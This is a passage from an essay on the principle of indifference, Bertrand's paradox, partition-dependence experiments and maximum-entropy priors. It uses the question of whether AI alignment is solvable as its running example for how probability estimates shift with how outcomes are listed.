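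Raising the upper limit on D to 1,000,000 would lower the chance of success from 1% to about 0.01% with a uniform prior over D, and from 50% to 33% with a log-uniform prior. With a uniform prior over speed, the chance would stay at about 99%.

### Is the logarithmic scale neutral?

The log-uniform prior has an advantage over the other two because it gives a 50% chance of success whether we start from difficulty or from speed. This is because the logarithm of 1/D is the logarithm of D with a minus sign. Squaring or cubing a quantity multiplies its logarithm by 2 or 3, which doesn't change the result either. A log-uniform prior would therefore give the same answer for the edges, areas and volumes of cubes, as long as the range excluded zero, which has no logarithm.

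A log-uniform prior doesn't solve the problem of the wine and water, a result van Fraassen credits to Peter Milne. Suppose water makes up between 10% and 90% of the mixture. A log-uniform prior over the ratio of wine to water gives a probability of 0.5 that at least half the liquid is water. A log-uniform prior over water's share of the total gives (log 0.9 − log 0.5)/(log 0.9 − log 0.1) ≈ 0.27. The results differ because converting the share into the ratio takes subtraction as well as division, and logarithms don't simplify subtraction.

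The same thing can happen with alignment. Suppose, again for illustration, that researchers have already spent 1,000 researcher-years on the problem, and that D is the effort still needed. We could instead measure difficulty by the total effort needed, counted from when work began, which would be between 1,001 and 11,000 researcher-years. The 100 researcher-years available would bring the total spent to 1,100, so a log-uniform prior over the total needed gives a chance of success of log(1,100/1,001)/log(11,000/1,001) ≈ 0.04. Counting from the start of the field instead of from today reduces the chance from 50% to 4%. A uniform prior would give about 1% either way, because adding 1,000 to every value doesn't change the lengths of the ranges.

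### Do the paradoxes refute the principle?

According to van Fraassen, most writers on Bertrand's puzzles have answered that the problems are not well posed. "At random" could mean several things, and we can't calculate a probability until someone specifies which quantity has the uniform prior. On this view, the principle of indifference is sound and Bertrand's question is incomplete. Van Fraassen thinks this answer gives up the principle, because its purpose was to turn an incompletely described problem into a definite one, and we would have no use for it if the problem already told us which scale to use.

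Shackel extends this argument by distinguishing two ways a problem can be ill-posed. A question can have a definite meaning but no unique answer, like a pair of simultaneous equations with infinitely many solutions. Or its meaning can be unclear, in which case we should first work out which question the person is asking. Bertrand's paradox refutes the principle of indifference only if Bertrand's question is ill-posed in the first way.

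Louis Marinoff argued in 1994 that the question is unclear, and that each way of drawing a chord gives a separate question with its own correct answer. Shackel disagrees. If a person asks the way to the bank of a river, the question isn't ambiguous just because several routes lead there. Bertrand likewise asked about random choice in general. If we don't know how someone chose the chord, we are ignorant of one more thing, and the principle was supposed to tell us what to believe when we are ignorant.

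We could respond by applying the principle again, this time to the scales, but the result would then depend on which scales we list, much as it earlier depended on the list of outcomes. In the alignment example, uniform priors over D, log D and 1/D give chances of success of 1/101, 1/2 and 100/101, which average exactly 1/2 if we weight them equally. But if researchers often duplicate each other's work, progress might grow only with the square root of effort, and we could measure difficulty by the progress required, √D. A uniform prior over √D gives (10 − 1)/(100 − 1) = 1/11, and including this fourth scale lowers the average to about 40%.

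Shackel makes this objection in general form. There are infinitely many ways to spread probability over the possible methods, none is the natural one, and using the principle to choose among them would raise the same question again. He concludes that Bertrand's paradox still refutes the principle, unless we give up the standard rule for adding infinitely many probabilities. He admits that he hasn't ruled out every solution, but he rejects the best-known one, by the physicist E. T. Jaynes. Jaynes derives 1/2 by requiring that the circle's size and position make no difference. In his 2024 book, also called *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, Shackel proposes a more general principle that limits where indifference applies.

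Sassoli de Bianchi (2026) gives the newest reply to Shackel in *Invariant universal averages and Bertrand's paradox*. He thinks we must first decide what is being thrown. A stick thrown across the circle gives 1/2, two pebbles that mark the ends of the chord give 1/3, and one pebble that marks its midpoint gives 1/4. He argues that we can then average over every possible way of throwing the object without the endless regress that Shackel describes. He proves that any averaging procedure that treats equal stretches of the scale alike produces the uniform prior on that scale.

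This answers part of Shackel's objection, but we still need to know which stretches are equal. Averaging in this way over all possible priors for D would give a 1% chance of success if we measure stretches in D, and 50% if we measure them in log D. Sassoli de Bianchi accepts this limit and proves it unavoidable, because no probability distribution can stay the same both when we rearrange equal stretches and when we distort the scale arbitrarily. A related paper, *Are quantum measurements universal?* (2026), concludes that indifference "cannot produce a notion of size out of nothing".

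For a stick or a pebble, physics can supply the notion of size. Norton notes in *Problems for Probability* that physics also justifies equal probabilities for the faces of a die. No comparable process has picked the difficulty of alignment at random from a range. To justify using D, log D or 1/D, we need to know something about how research problems yield to effort, such as how often similar problems turned out to be ten times harder than expected. Without such knowledge, we can't use the principle of indifference to choose between 1%, 50% and 99%, whether we call the principle false or the question incomplete.

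### A defence that gives up the number

In *A Defense of the Principle of Indifference*, Novack tries to save the principle by weakening it. In his version, a person with no more reason to believe one claim than another shouldn't lean towards either. This doesn't require the person to give the two claims equal probabilities, or any probabilities at all.

The paradox still threatens this version, as the alignment example shows. On the scale of D, the ranges 1 to 100 and 100 to 199 have the same length, so we have no reason to lean towards either. On the logarithmic scale, 1 to 100 and 100 to 10,000 have the same length, so again we have no reason to lean towards either. If these ties carried over from one pair to the next, we shouldn't lean towards either 100 to 199 or 100 to 10,000. But we should clearly find 100 to 10,000 more likely, because 100 to 199 is only a small part of it.

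Roger White, another defender of the principle, denies that both ties exist. Novack objects that we would then need a reason to favour one range in at least one of the pairs, even though we supposedly know nothing relevant. Novack accepts both ties but denies that they imply a third. His example, adapted from Branden Fitelson, is a witness who glimpsed a getaway car and is trying to pick out its colour from a long row of swatches. Neighbouring swatches look the same, so the witness never has more reason to pick one than the next. But the swatches at the two ends can look quite different, and the witness may have good reason to prefer one of them.

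The comparison is imperfect because the witness's ties fail to carry over when many differences too small to see add up to a visible one, whereas the ranges of D have exact limits and only two ties connect them. The defence also has a drawback, which Novack acknowledges. If one claim is as probable as a second, and the second is as probable as a third, then the first must be as probable as the third. Ties that don't carry over therefore can't be ties between probabilities. Someone who accepts the defence can say they have no more reason to expect D to be below 100 than above it, but they can't conclude that the chance of success is 50%.

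## Do people's probability estimates really depend on how the options are listed?

The principle of indifference is a rule about what people ought to believe, but many people follow something like it without having heard of it. As Fox and Levav (2004) recount in *Partition–Edit–Count*, the psychologists Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin asked college students unfamiliar questions, such as how likely they were to get cancer by age 40. Many answered 50%, reasoning that it would either happen or not. The fifty-fifty judgement about alignment can come from the same reasoning.

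The terms "ignorance prior" and "partition dependence" come from psychologists who study people's probability estimates. Their experiments test whether the estimates change when only the list of outcomes is changed, and whether knowing more about the subject prevents this.

### Two ways of asking about Sunday

The question "How likely is Sunday to be hotter than every other day next week?" suggests two outcomes, since Sunday either will or won't be hotter. The question "How likely is it that next week's hottest day will be Sunday?" suggests seven, one for each day. Both questions are about the same event, but the ignorance prior, which gives each outcome equal probability, is 1/2 for the first and 1/7 for the second.

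Fox and Rottenstreich (2003), in *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, asked students at American universities to estimate probabilities. In one experiment, with questions about the weather, a college lacrosse title and the stock market, 41 people saw wordings that suggested two outcomes and 53 saw wordings that suggested a longer list. In the longer-list group, 49% gave the ignorance prior for that list (the probability if every option on it is equally likely), compared with 19% in the two-outcome group.

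A longer list can also raise people's estimates, so the effect isn't just that longer lists make any event sound less likely. Fox and Rottenstreich asked 42 people how likely it was that the hottest day would be a weekday. Because five of the seven days are weekdays, the ignorance prior is 5/7 with the seven-way wording and 1/2 with the two-way wording. The average estimate was 72% with the seven-way wording and 61% with the two-way wording.

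The effect also appeared when people had some relevant information. Participants learned that a company would hire 10 of 100 applicants and read part of a recommendation letter that called one applicant bright and hardworking but somewhat set in her ways. The median estimate that she would get an offer was 40% when the wording presented two outcomes and 23% when it drew attention to the other applicants.

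In a final experiment, participants chose between $10 for certain and $50 if General Motors' shares rose by more that day than any of the other 29 stocks in the Dow Jones index. When the wording suggested two outcomes, 23% took the bet, compared with 11% when it suggested 30. The wording seemed to affect people's choices as well as the probabilities they reported.

### What held up in a larger test

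These samples were small, with 20 to 74 people for each wording. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated four of the five original experiments with 603 Americans recruited online. Reviewers approved their plan before they collected any data. The average estimates were:

| Event | Ignorance prior for the longer list | Two-way wording | Longer-list wording |
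|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day | 1/7 | 31.9% | 26.7% |
| Michigan wins the lacrosse title | 1/7 | 27.7% | 25.1% |
| IBM's shares rise most in the index | 1/30 | 19.8% | 18.0% |
| The hottest day is a weekday | 5/7 | 56.8% | 66.9% |
| The applicant gets an offer | 1/10 | 59.9% | 47.5% |

All five differences are in the predicted direction, but not all are large enough to rule out chance. The lacrosse difference was statistically significant in a test that compares how the answers rank, but not in one that compares averages. The IBM difference wasn't significant in either. The bet result didn't replicate either. With the two-way wording, 21% took the bet, compared with 24% with the other wording, a small difference in the opposite direction to the one predicted. Most of the effects that did replicate were weaker than in 2003.

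Ding and Feldman call the replication mostly successful, while an online atlas of replications, FORRT's *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, lists the outcome as "mixed". The effect on estimates of everyday events is fairly solid, but this replication doesn't support the idea that changing the wording alters people's bets. The original experiment also paid some participants according to their choice, whereas the replication paid no one that way.

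Wording is also a weak way to change the list a person has in mind. Even with the two-way wording of the Sunday question, 34% of participants gave an answer close to 1/7, and only 19% gave one close to 1/2. People asked about alignment may rely more on the list the question suggests, because no list of ways to solve alignment is nearly as familiar as the seven days of the week.

### When the list is on the page

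A survey can list the outcomes and ask for a probability for each, so respondents don't have to infer a list from the wording. Decision analysts, who help organisations make choices under uncertainty, often collect estimates this way. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found in five studies that listing outcomes shifts people's answers towards equal probabilities for each one. They suggest that people start from equal probabilities and adjust too little for what they know. The shift occurred with both separate events and ranges of a continuous quantity, and it affected leading experts in decision analysis.

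In 1978, Fischhoff and colleagues studied fault trees, which are diagrams of the ways a system can fail. When they left some causes off a diagram of why a car won't start, people moved too little of the missing probability to "all other problems". Similarly, someone who sees a list of only three obstacles to alignment may underestimate the chance of failing for some other reason.

Some of these shifts have more innocent explanations. A long list may remind people of possibilities they had overlooked, and so give them a good reason to change their estimates. People may also interpret a vague category differently when the categories around it change, or guess what answer the researcher wants. According to Fox and Clemen, these explanations can't fully account for partition dependence.

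*Entropy Regularized Belief Reporting* (Suleymanov, 2025) reviews earlier studies that found the effect in other professions, including professional forecasters, lawyers, doctors, options traders and car mechanics. AI researchers aren't among them, but it would be surprising if they were immune.

### How far knowledge weakens the effect

In *Between Ignorance and Truth* (2006), Kelly See, Fox and Rottenstreich tested the role of learning. In some of their experiments, participants watched coloured shapes flash on a screen and then judged how likely a given colour or shape was. Black was one of two colours and triangles were one of four shapes, so the ignorance priors were 1/2 and 1/4. Even when black objects and triangles had appeared equally often, estimates leaned towards 1/2 for black and 1/4 for triangles. The bias was stronger when participants had less chance to learn the frequencies.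 Fox and Clemen likewise found that it is weaker when people know more about the subject.

Evidence can also mislead people who count outcomes. In an experiment by Fox and Levav, the experimenter shuffled five cards, one of them an ace, then dealt two to the participant and kept three, so the probability that he held the ace was 3/5. In some rounds he looked at his cards and turned up one or two that weren't the ace. He could do this wherever the ace was, so the probability stayed at 3/5. But most participants excluded the exposed cards and counted the rest. The median answer fell from 3/5 with no cards exposed to 1/2 with one and 1/3 with two.

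Someone who follows news about alignment could make a similar mistake. Suppose a critic sets out to describe two failed methods. If many methods have failed, the critic can find two whether or not another one works, so a reader who crosses those two off a list and counts what remains will become too pessimistic. Failures reported by someone who tested methods chosen at random would be better evidence.

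### A model of the mixture

Fox and Rottenstreich proposed a formula for how people combine the list with the evidence. In the form that Fox and Levav give, using λ (lambda) for the weight on the evidence:

judged odds = (n₁/n₂)^(1 − λ) × (s₁/s₂)^λ

Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. The claim is true in n₁ of the listed outcomes and false in n₂. The evidence for the claim has strength s₁, and the evidence against it has strength s₂. The weight λ runs from 0 to 1. The estimate equals the ignorance prior when λ is 0, and the list has no effect when λ is 1.

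Suppose a person finds the evidence for and against "alignment is solvable" equally strong, so that s₁/s₂ = 1. On Martin's ten-level scale, alignment is solvable at nine levels and unsolvable at one. If λ is 0.5, the judged odds are 9^0.5 = 3, or a probability of 75%. A list with one entry for "solvable" and nine for different obstacles would give odds of 1/3, or a probability of 25%.

Suleymanov estimated a similar weight. In his model, a person has an underlying probability for each outcome, raises it to the power λ, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the outcomes within each side are equally likely, this gives the same answer as the formula above, with the underlying odds in place of s₁/s₂.

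He used data from Daniel Benjamin and colleagues, who asked people how many heads would come up in ten tosses of a fair coin, dividing the possible results in several ways. The best estimate of λ was 0.23 for 104 customers at a food court in Pittsburgh and 0.69 for 308 students at Berkeley. Applied to someone who is really fifty-fifty about alignment, these weights would give the following probabilities of "solvable":

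| List | λ = 1 | λ = 0.69 | λ = 0.23 | λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solvable or unsolvable | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Two ways to be solvable, one to be unsolvable | 50% | 55% | 63% | 67% |
| Nine ways to be solvable, one to be unsolvable | 50% | 66% | 84% | 90% |

These figures are only illustrations, because nobody knows λ for questions about alignment and it may vary between lists. When the Berkeley students divided the ten tosses into fewer than five heads, exactly five and more than five, they gave each outcome a probability close to 1/3, although the correct values are about 38%, 25% and 38%. But with a list of five outcomes they exaggerated the differences, which put the best estimate of λ above 2. Suleymanov therefore lets λ vary with the list, which fits the data better but makes it harder to predict answers to a new list.

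The formula also shows why a yes-or-no question isn't a neutral standard. Suppose someone's evidence favours "solvable" by 4 to 1, which would justify a probability of 80%. With λ at 0.5, a two-way question pulls the answer towards one half, giving odds of 4^0.5 = 2, or 67%. The ten-level list gives odds of 3 × 2 = 6, or 86%.

### Getting better estimates

One precaution is to tell respondents that their probabilities must add up to 1. Suleymanov cites a 1974 experiment by Karl Teigen in which people who weren't told this tended to give probabilities that added up to more than 1. They probably compared each outcome separately with its negation, like the newcomer whose probabilities for three claims about alignment added up to 3/2. The instruction makes the answers within one list consistent, but it doesn't stop them from changing when the outcomes are listed differently.

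Another approach is to ask several questions and correct for the pull toward the ignorance prior. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* (Clemen and Ulu, 2008) models a reported probability as a weighted average of the underlying belief and the ignorance prior. If every question has two possible answers, the ignorance prior adds the same amount to each reported probability, so subtracting one from another cancels it.

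Suppose someone believes that alignment has a 20% chance of taking at most 100 researcher-years, a 50% chance of taking at most 1,000, and a 90% chance of taking at most 10,000. If they give 70% of the weight to these beliefs and 30% to the ignorance prior of 1/2, they will report probabilities of 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.15 = 29%, 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.15 = 50%, and 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.15 = 78%. The first and last are distorted, but the differences between successive estimates are 21 and 28 points, in the same 3-to-4 ratio as the true differences of 30 and 40. An analyst could recover this ratio without knowing how much weight the person gave the ignorance prior. Clemen and Ulu's method is based on this kind of additivity, and their preliminary evidence suggests that it reduces partition dependence.

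Asking for a range instead of a single number doesn't solve the problem. In two studies, Smithson and Segale (2009), in *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities*, found that the lower and upper limits people gave also depended on the number of outcomes, even though people who don't know could in theory give a range wide enough to cover the answers from several lists.

### Surveys of AI researchers

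The research project AI Impacts has asked AI researchers about nearly the same milestone in two ways. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the results of the project's 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Some estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others estimated when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. The combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations. Since occupations are made up of tasks, a real difference between the two milestones can't easily explain a 69-year gap.

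This shows that AI researchers' answers can depend heavily on how a question is asked, but it doesn't isolate partition dependence. "Task" and "occupation" may bring different things to mind, and respondents who forecast the automation of all occupations had first considered particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon. Thinking about a surgeon's work could make full automation seem further away even if nobody was counting outcomes.

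Two other questions in the survey are closer to the experiments on lists. Researchers who were asked how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power gave a median of 5%. A separate group, asked how likely the same outcome is to result from people's inability to control advanced AI, gave a median of 10%. The second outcome is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. Some of the difference may come from chance and from people's habit of rounding to 5% or 10%. But the result resembles a finding about insurance that Suleymanov describes, in which many people would pay more for a policy that covers hospital stays for any disease or accident than for one that covers hospital stays for any reason, although the second covers everything the first does.

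### How to test this for alignment

There appears to be no published experiment that gives people different lists of outcomes and asks whether alignment is solvable. Such an experiment would be easy to run. Every participant would read the same definition of "solvable in principle" and be told that the probabilities must add up to 100%. The researchers would then randomly assign each person to one of four versions:

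- **Two outcomes:** solvable or unsolvable.
- **Three solutions:** three kinds of method that might work, plus "unsolvable".
- **Three obstacles:** three reasons alignment might be impossible, plus "solvable".
- **Two outcomes with descriptions:** the participant reads about all the methods and obstacles, then chooses probabilities for "solvable" and "unsolvable".

If reading the descriptions in the last version changes people's estimates as much as the longer lists do, people are responding to the ideas and not to the number of entries. Ding and Feldman calculated that about 300 people per wording would be enough to detect effects of roughly the size they found for the weather. Recruiting that many people from the general public is realistic, but there are few alignment researchers, so a test on them might have to give each person two versions several weeks apart.

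The results could also reveal what people would believe without the influence of the list. Suppose, for illustration, that the average probability of "solvable" is 70% with three solutions and 50% with three obstacles, and treat these averages as one person's answers. The odds are 7/3 and 1. In Fox and Rottenstreich's formula, the list multiplies the odds by 3^(1 − λ) in one version and divides them by the same amount in the other:

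- Dividing the two odds removes the evidence and leaves 9^(1 − λ) = 7/3, so λ ≈ 0.61.
- Multiplying them removes the list and leaves (s₁/s₂)^(2λ) = 7/3, so s₁/s₂ ≈ 2.

The evidence alone would then support a probability of about 2/3. The formula also predicts that the people who saw only two outcomes will answer about 60% on average, because 2^0.61 ≈ 1.53 and 1.53/2.53 ≈ 0.60. If their average were 45%, the formula would be wrong for this question, and we would have to discard the estimate of 2/3 too.

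## Does choosing the prior of maximum entropy remove the dependence?

Keynes avoided contradictions by refusing to give a number in cases like alignment. Jaynes wanted a rule that would give a number and also use partial knowledge. For example, someone may think that alignment is probably fairly hard but be unable to say much more. The principle of indifference cannot use that kind of information.

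Jaynes built on a formula that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, published in 1948. Suppose a partition has n cells with probabilities p₁ to pₙ. The entropy of this set of probabilities, or distribution, is:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + pₙ log pₙ)

Entropy is higher when the probability is spread more evenly across the cells. Measured in bits, which means using logarithms to base 2, it is 0 when one cell has all the probability. With two cells, a 90–10 split has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, and a 50–50 split has the maximum of 1 bit.

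Jaynes (1957), in *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics*, proposed that we choose the distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit what we know. He called this choice "maximally noncommittal with regard to missing information". The philosopher Jon Williamson (2023) gives an example in *Where do we stand on maximal entropy?* An experiment has four possible outcomes, and we know only that one of them has a probability of 0.1. We could divide the other 0.9 in infinitely many ways, but an even division has the highest entropy, so each of the other three outcomes gets 0.3.

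If we know nothing, the only requirement is that the probabilities add up to 1. Moving a little probability from a likelier cell to a less likely one then always raises the entropy, so entropy is highest when all cells are equally likely, as the principle of indifference prescribes. "Solvable" still gets 1/2 on the two-cell list and 2/3 on the list that separates existing methods from undiscovered ones. Jaynes's rule can improve on indifference only when we have information that further constrains the probabilities.

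### Five levels and a known average

We can score Olah's five levels of difficulty from 1 for "trivial" to 5 for "impossible". If we assume, for illustration, that the average score should be 3.5, many distributions fit. For example, we could give levels 3 and 4 a probability of one half each, but that distribution has an entropy of only 1 bit.

To find the highest entropy, we use a standard method from calculus, Lagrange multipliers. If sᵢ is the score of cell i, and we use natural logarithms, the maximum must satisfy this equation for every cell:

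−log pᵢ − 1 + α + βsᵢ = 0

The numbers α and β are constants that make the probabilities add up to 1 and the average come out right. Solving for pᵢ gives an exponential:

pᵢ = e^(βsᵢ)/Z, where Z is the sum of e^(βsⱼ) over all the cells

An average of 3.5 requires β ≈ 0.257, which makes each level about 1.29 times as probable as the one below it. "Impossible" gets about 31%, and the entropy is 2.23 bits.

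Now divide "impossible" into two cells, one where alignment is incoherent as a goal and one where the goal is coherent but nobody can instil it. Both have a score of 5, and the average is still 3.5, so we have learned nothing new about how hard alignment is. The probabilities change anyway:

| Level | Score | "Impossible" as one cell | "Impossible" as two cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 1 | 11.2% | 13.9% |
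| Steam engine | 2 | 14.5% | 15.0% |
| Apollo | 3 | 18.7% | 16.1% |
| P versus NP | 4 | 24.2% | 17.4% |
| Impossible | 5 | 31.3% | 37.6% in total |

Without the constraint, the same division would raise the probability of "impossible" from 1/5 (20%) to 2/6 (33%). Knowing the average therefore cuts the increase from about 13 percentage points to about 6. Six equally probable cells, two of them scored 5, would already average 3.33, so the probabilities need less adjustment to reach an average of 3.5. Each level is now only 1.08 times as probable as the one below it, counting only one of the two "impossible" cells.

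The constraint also limits how far someone can raise the probability of "impossible" by adding cells. With nine kinds of impossibility, "impossible" has a probability of 48%, compared with 9/13, or 69%, without the constraint. However many kinds we list, it can't exceed 62.5%. A higher probability would raise the average above 3.5 even if all the remaining probability were at level 1, since 0.625 × 5 + 0.375 × 1 = 3.5.

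### Where the dependence comes from

Maximizing entropy gives the same result as starting with equal probabilities for all the cells and then changing them as little as possible, as measured by relative entropy, to satisfy the constraints. Halpern and Koller, in *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference*, use this fact to trace the dependence to the equal starting probabilities. They also show that splitting every cell into the same number of parts leaves the result unchanged.

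This rules out the trick with the digit of pi, which raised "solvable" from 1/2 to 2/3 by splitting only that side. If we split every outcome by whether the billionth digit of pi is even, we get four cells, two solvable and two unsolvable, and "solvable" stays at 1/2. According to *Measure Selection* (2013), maximum entropy gives the same probabilities when we add an unrelated term to the vocabulary. The probabilities can change when we replace a term with a more detailed description of the same thing, as when "solvable" becomes "solvable by known methods or only by new ones".

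Halpern and Koller prove that if a method gives the same answers when we redescribe a problem, and is also unaffected by irrelevant information, it supports essentially no conclusions beyond those that follow logically from the constraints. Their example is an object about which we know nothing. Suppose a method gives "colourful" a probability strictly between 0 and 1, such as 0.5. We know just as little about whether the object is "red", "blue" or "green", so each of these must also get 0.5. But if "colourful" means "red, blue or green", that combination must get 0.5 too, which is possible only if the three colours always occur together.

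For the five levels, an average of 3.5 implies only that the probability of "impossible" is between 0 and 62.5%. That range is the same however we divide "impossible". To get a single number such as 31%, we have to let the result depend on how the outcomes are listed.

### The background measure

We can get 38% without splitting anything, by keeping five cells and counting "impossible" twice. Let mᵢ be the weight of cell i before we apply the constraint. The quantity to maximize becomes the entropy relative to these weights, and the solution changes accordingly:

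H = −Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/mᵢ), which gives pᵢ proportional to mᵢ × e^(βsᵢ)

Σ means a sum over all the cells. Weights of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 2 give "impossible" 37.6%, as the split did. Grünwald (2013), in *Maximum Entropy and the Glasses You are Looking Through*, proves that choosing different weights has the same effect as choosing a different list. The ordinary formula for entropy implicitly gives every cell a weight of 1.

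With a continuous quantity such as D, the effort alignment would take, there are no cells to count, and we have to choose the weights openly. Replacing the sum in Shannon's formula by an integral gives −∫p(x) log p(x) dx, but the distribution that maximizes this depends on whether x stands for D, log D or 1/D. Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, started from a list of discrete points instead and let them become more and more closely spaced. He arrived at:

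H = −∫p(x) log(p(x)/m(x)) dx

Here m(x), the background measure, is proportional to how densely the points were packed around x. If we convert m along with p when we switch scales, both change by the same factor. Their ratio stays the same, so the entropy no longer depends on the scale.

But we still have to choose m. If we know only that x lies between two limits, the distribution with the highest entropy is m itself, rescaled to add up to 1. Jaynes acknowledged that m is therefore the prior for "complete ignorance", and that finding it is the "ancient" problem that had always troubled Bayesian statistics. *Maximum Probability Theorem* (2019) cites the statisticians Kass and Wasserman for the same point, that the procedure is circular.

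In the earlier example, with a budget of 100 researcher-years and a D between 1 and 10,000, choosing m means choosing between the same three scales. Suppose we also know, again for illustration, that there is a 50% chance that D is at most 1,000. Maximum entropy keeps the shape of m on each side of 1,000 and rescales each side to 50%. The chance of success is then half the share of the lower side that lies below 100:

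| Measure uniform over | Without the constraint | With the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| D | about 1% | 0.5 × 99/999 ≈ 5% |
| log D | 50% | 0.5 × 2/3 ≈ 33% |
| 1/D | about 99% | 0.5 × 0.99/0.999 ≈ 50% |

As with the five levels, the constraint brings the answers closer together but doesn't determine which one to choose. Jaynes thought that transformation groups, sets of changes that leave a problem essentially the same, could often determine m.

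### The case for the rule

Jaynes's main requirement was that two people with the same information should assign the same probabilities. He reported that in several years of routine use in physics and engineering, his rule had never failed to give a useful and reasonable result for a discrete set of outcomes. In problems like these, the subject matter often determines the list of outcomes. In one of his examples, an impurity atom can sit at any of n positions in a crystal, and the crystal determines those positions. Grünwald likewise considers the dependence a problem only where there is no natural list of outcomes, which excludes cases like the roll of a die.

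The rule can also be useful when its predictions are wrong. In the 19th century, the physicist Willard Gibbs derived what were in effect maximum entropy distributions for the molecules of a substance, but by 1900 it was clear that they gave the wrong values for properties such as the heat needed to warm it. According to Jaynes, the failure showed that a constraint was missing, namely that energy comes in discrete levels. The failure was one of the first clues to quantum theory. Physicists can learn from such failures because they can repeat the measurement and see that the prediction keeps failing. Nobody can find a missing constraint on the difficulty of alignment this way, because the problem can't be solved many times and the results compared with 31%.

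Williamson, who defends a version of the rule as part of what he calls objective Bayesianism, accepts that the answer depends on the list. His list contains every basic possibility that the person's language can express. He thinks this dependence on language is fairly harmless, because languages develop to describe the world efficiently and so contain implicit evidence about it. A distinction that a community has kept for centuries has probably been useful.

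This defence is weaker for alignment. People have had only a few years to develop a vocabulary for it, and they chose much of that vocabulary for planning research. The language also divides the outcomes in several ways. The rule gives 1/2 if the language has only the word "solvable", and 7/8, by the count Keynes preferred for the urn, if it has a separate statement for each of three possible methods. Halpern and Koller likewise get 1/2 or 7/8 for "colourful", depending on whether the language also has words for red, blue and green.

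Halpern and Koller partly agree with Williamson that a choice of language carries information, but they describe a case where this seems wrong. Two robots have different sensors, and therefore different vocabularies, and neither has observed anything yet. If their vocabularies made them disagree about how far away a tree is, they would have to change their estimates after swapping sensors, even though neither had seen the tree.

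### Maximum entropy as a cautious bet

Another defence treats the maximum entropy distribution as protection against the worst case rather than as an estimate. Suppose each person receives a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability they gave to the outcome that turns out to be true. The penalty is zero for someone who was certain and right, and it grows without limit as p approaches zero. Grünwald shows that the maximum entropy distribution gives the lowest expected penalty in the worst case that the constraints allow. Williamson uses a similar result to justify choosing the distribution of maximum entropy.

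With five outcomes and no constraints, assigning equal probabilities gives a penalty of log 5 ≈ 1.61, whichever outcome is true. Any other distribution gives some outcome a probability below 1/5, and the penalty is higher if that outcome is true. If the penalty depends only on whether alignment is solvable, there are two outcomes, and the safest choice is to give each a probability of 1/2, for a penalty of log 2 ≈ 0.69.

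This supports the fifty-fifty judgement in a way that indifference alone did not, but only as a move in a particular game. If the game also asked which of nine obstacles makes alignment unsolvable, the safest answer would give "solvable" a probability of only 1/10. Grünwald accepts this and suggests treating the distribution as a strategy that may suit one prediction and not another, rather than as a guess at the true probabilities. A funder deciding whether to pay for more alignment research faces neither game's penalty, so neither number is automatically right for that decision.

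### What could anyone honestly put in?

Jaynes accepted only what he called testable information. For any proposed distribution, we must be able to tell unambiguously whether it agrees with the information. "There is at least a 90-percent probability that θ > 10" passes this test. Jaynes's example of information that fails is "Jones was very pleased at the suggestion that θ might be greater than 100." This may well be relevant if we respect Jones's judgement, but it doesn't tell us which distributions to exclude.

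Many expert beliefs about alignment are more like the remark about Jones. We could translate Hubinger's mild scepticism about the P versus NP level as "at most 15%", but another reader might choose 30%.

An average score of 3.5 is testable, but it is hard to see how anyone could know it. In Jaynes's crystal example, the average came from X-ray experiments and summarized many previous cases. There is only one alignment problem, so there are no previous cases to average. A survey could supply an average of experts' opinions, but their answers may depend on how the survey lists the outcomes.

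The scores are also arbitrary, since the steps between levels may be unequal. Giving "impossible" a score of 10 instead of 5, while keeping the average at 3.5, lowers its probability from 31% to 14%. Measuring difficulty in researcher-years would give the scores a definite meaning, but an impossible problem would take infinitely many, so the average would be infinite if "impossible" had any probability above zero. Stating a finite average would therefore assume that alignment is solvable.

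Some weaker constraints are easier to defend. Years of work without a solution might justify removing the "trivial" level. "Impossible" then gets 1/4 if it is one cell and 2/5 if it is split into two. Or someone might be willing to say that levels 4 and 5 together deserve at least half the probability. With five cells, the rule gives them exactly half, so "impossible" gets 25%. After the split, three of the six equal cells are at those levels, so the constraint is already met and "impossible" gets 33%, the same as without the constraint.

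A constraint on the probability of "impossible" would remove the dependence for that statement. If we knew that the probability was 10%, it would stay at 10% however many cells we divided "impossible" into, and the rule would only spread the other 90% over the remaining levels. Williamson treats choosing the constraints as a separate task that comes before applying the rule. For alignment, that task would include finding evidence for the 10%.

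## Do invariance arguments and Jeffreys priors remove the dependence?

The maximum entropy rule does not specify which background measure to use for a continuous quantity such as difficulty. Jaynes tried to derive this measure from his requirement that the same information should lead to the same probabilities. He looked for sets of changes, called transformation groups, that turn a problem into another one about which we have the same information. The prior must then have the same form before and after each change.

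For example, we can swap the names of the two sides of a coin. If we know nothing that distinguishes the sides, we know as much about the renamed coin as about the original. Heads and tails must then have the same probability, 1/2. Jaynes described this as indifference between problems rather than between events.

We could try the same swap with "solvable" and "unsolvable". To someone who treats the two words as meaningless labels, the swapped question looks the same, so each gets a probability of 1/2. But "solvable" means that at least one method works, and "unsolvable" means that every method fails. One working method would therefore settle the question, while one failed method would not. For anyone who understands the words, swapping them changes the problem, so the argument no longer supports 1/2 or any other number.

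### How symmetry gives one half for the chord

Jaynes's best-known use of the method is his answer to Bertrand's question about a random chord, where three ways of drawing the chord had given probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. In *The Well-Posed Problem*, Jaynes (1973) imagined throwing long straws at a circle on the floor. Bertrand didn't specify which way the observer faces, how large the circle is or exactly where it lies. Jaynes argued that if Bertrand's question has a definite answer, it can't depend on any of these.

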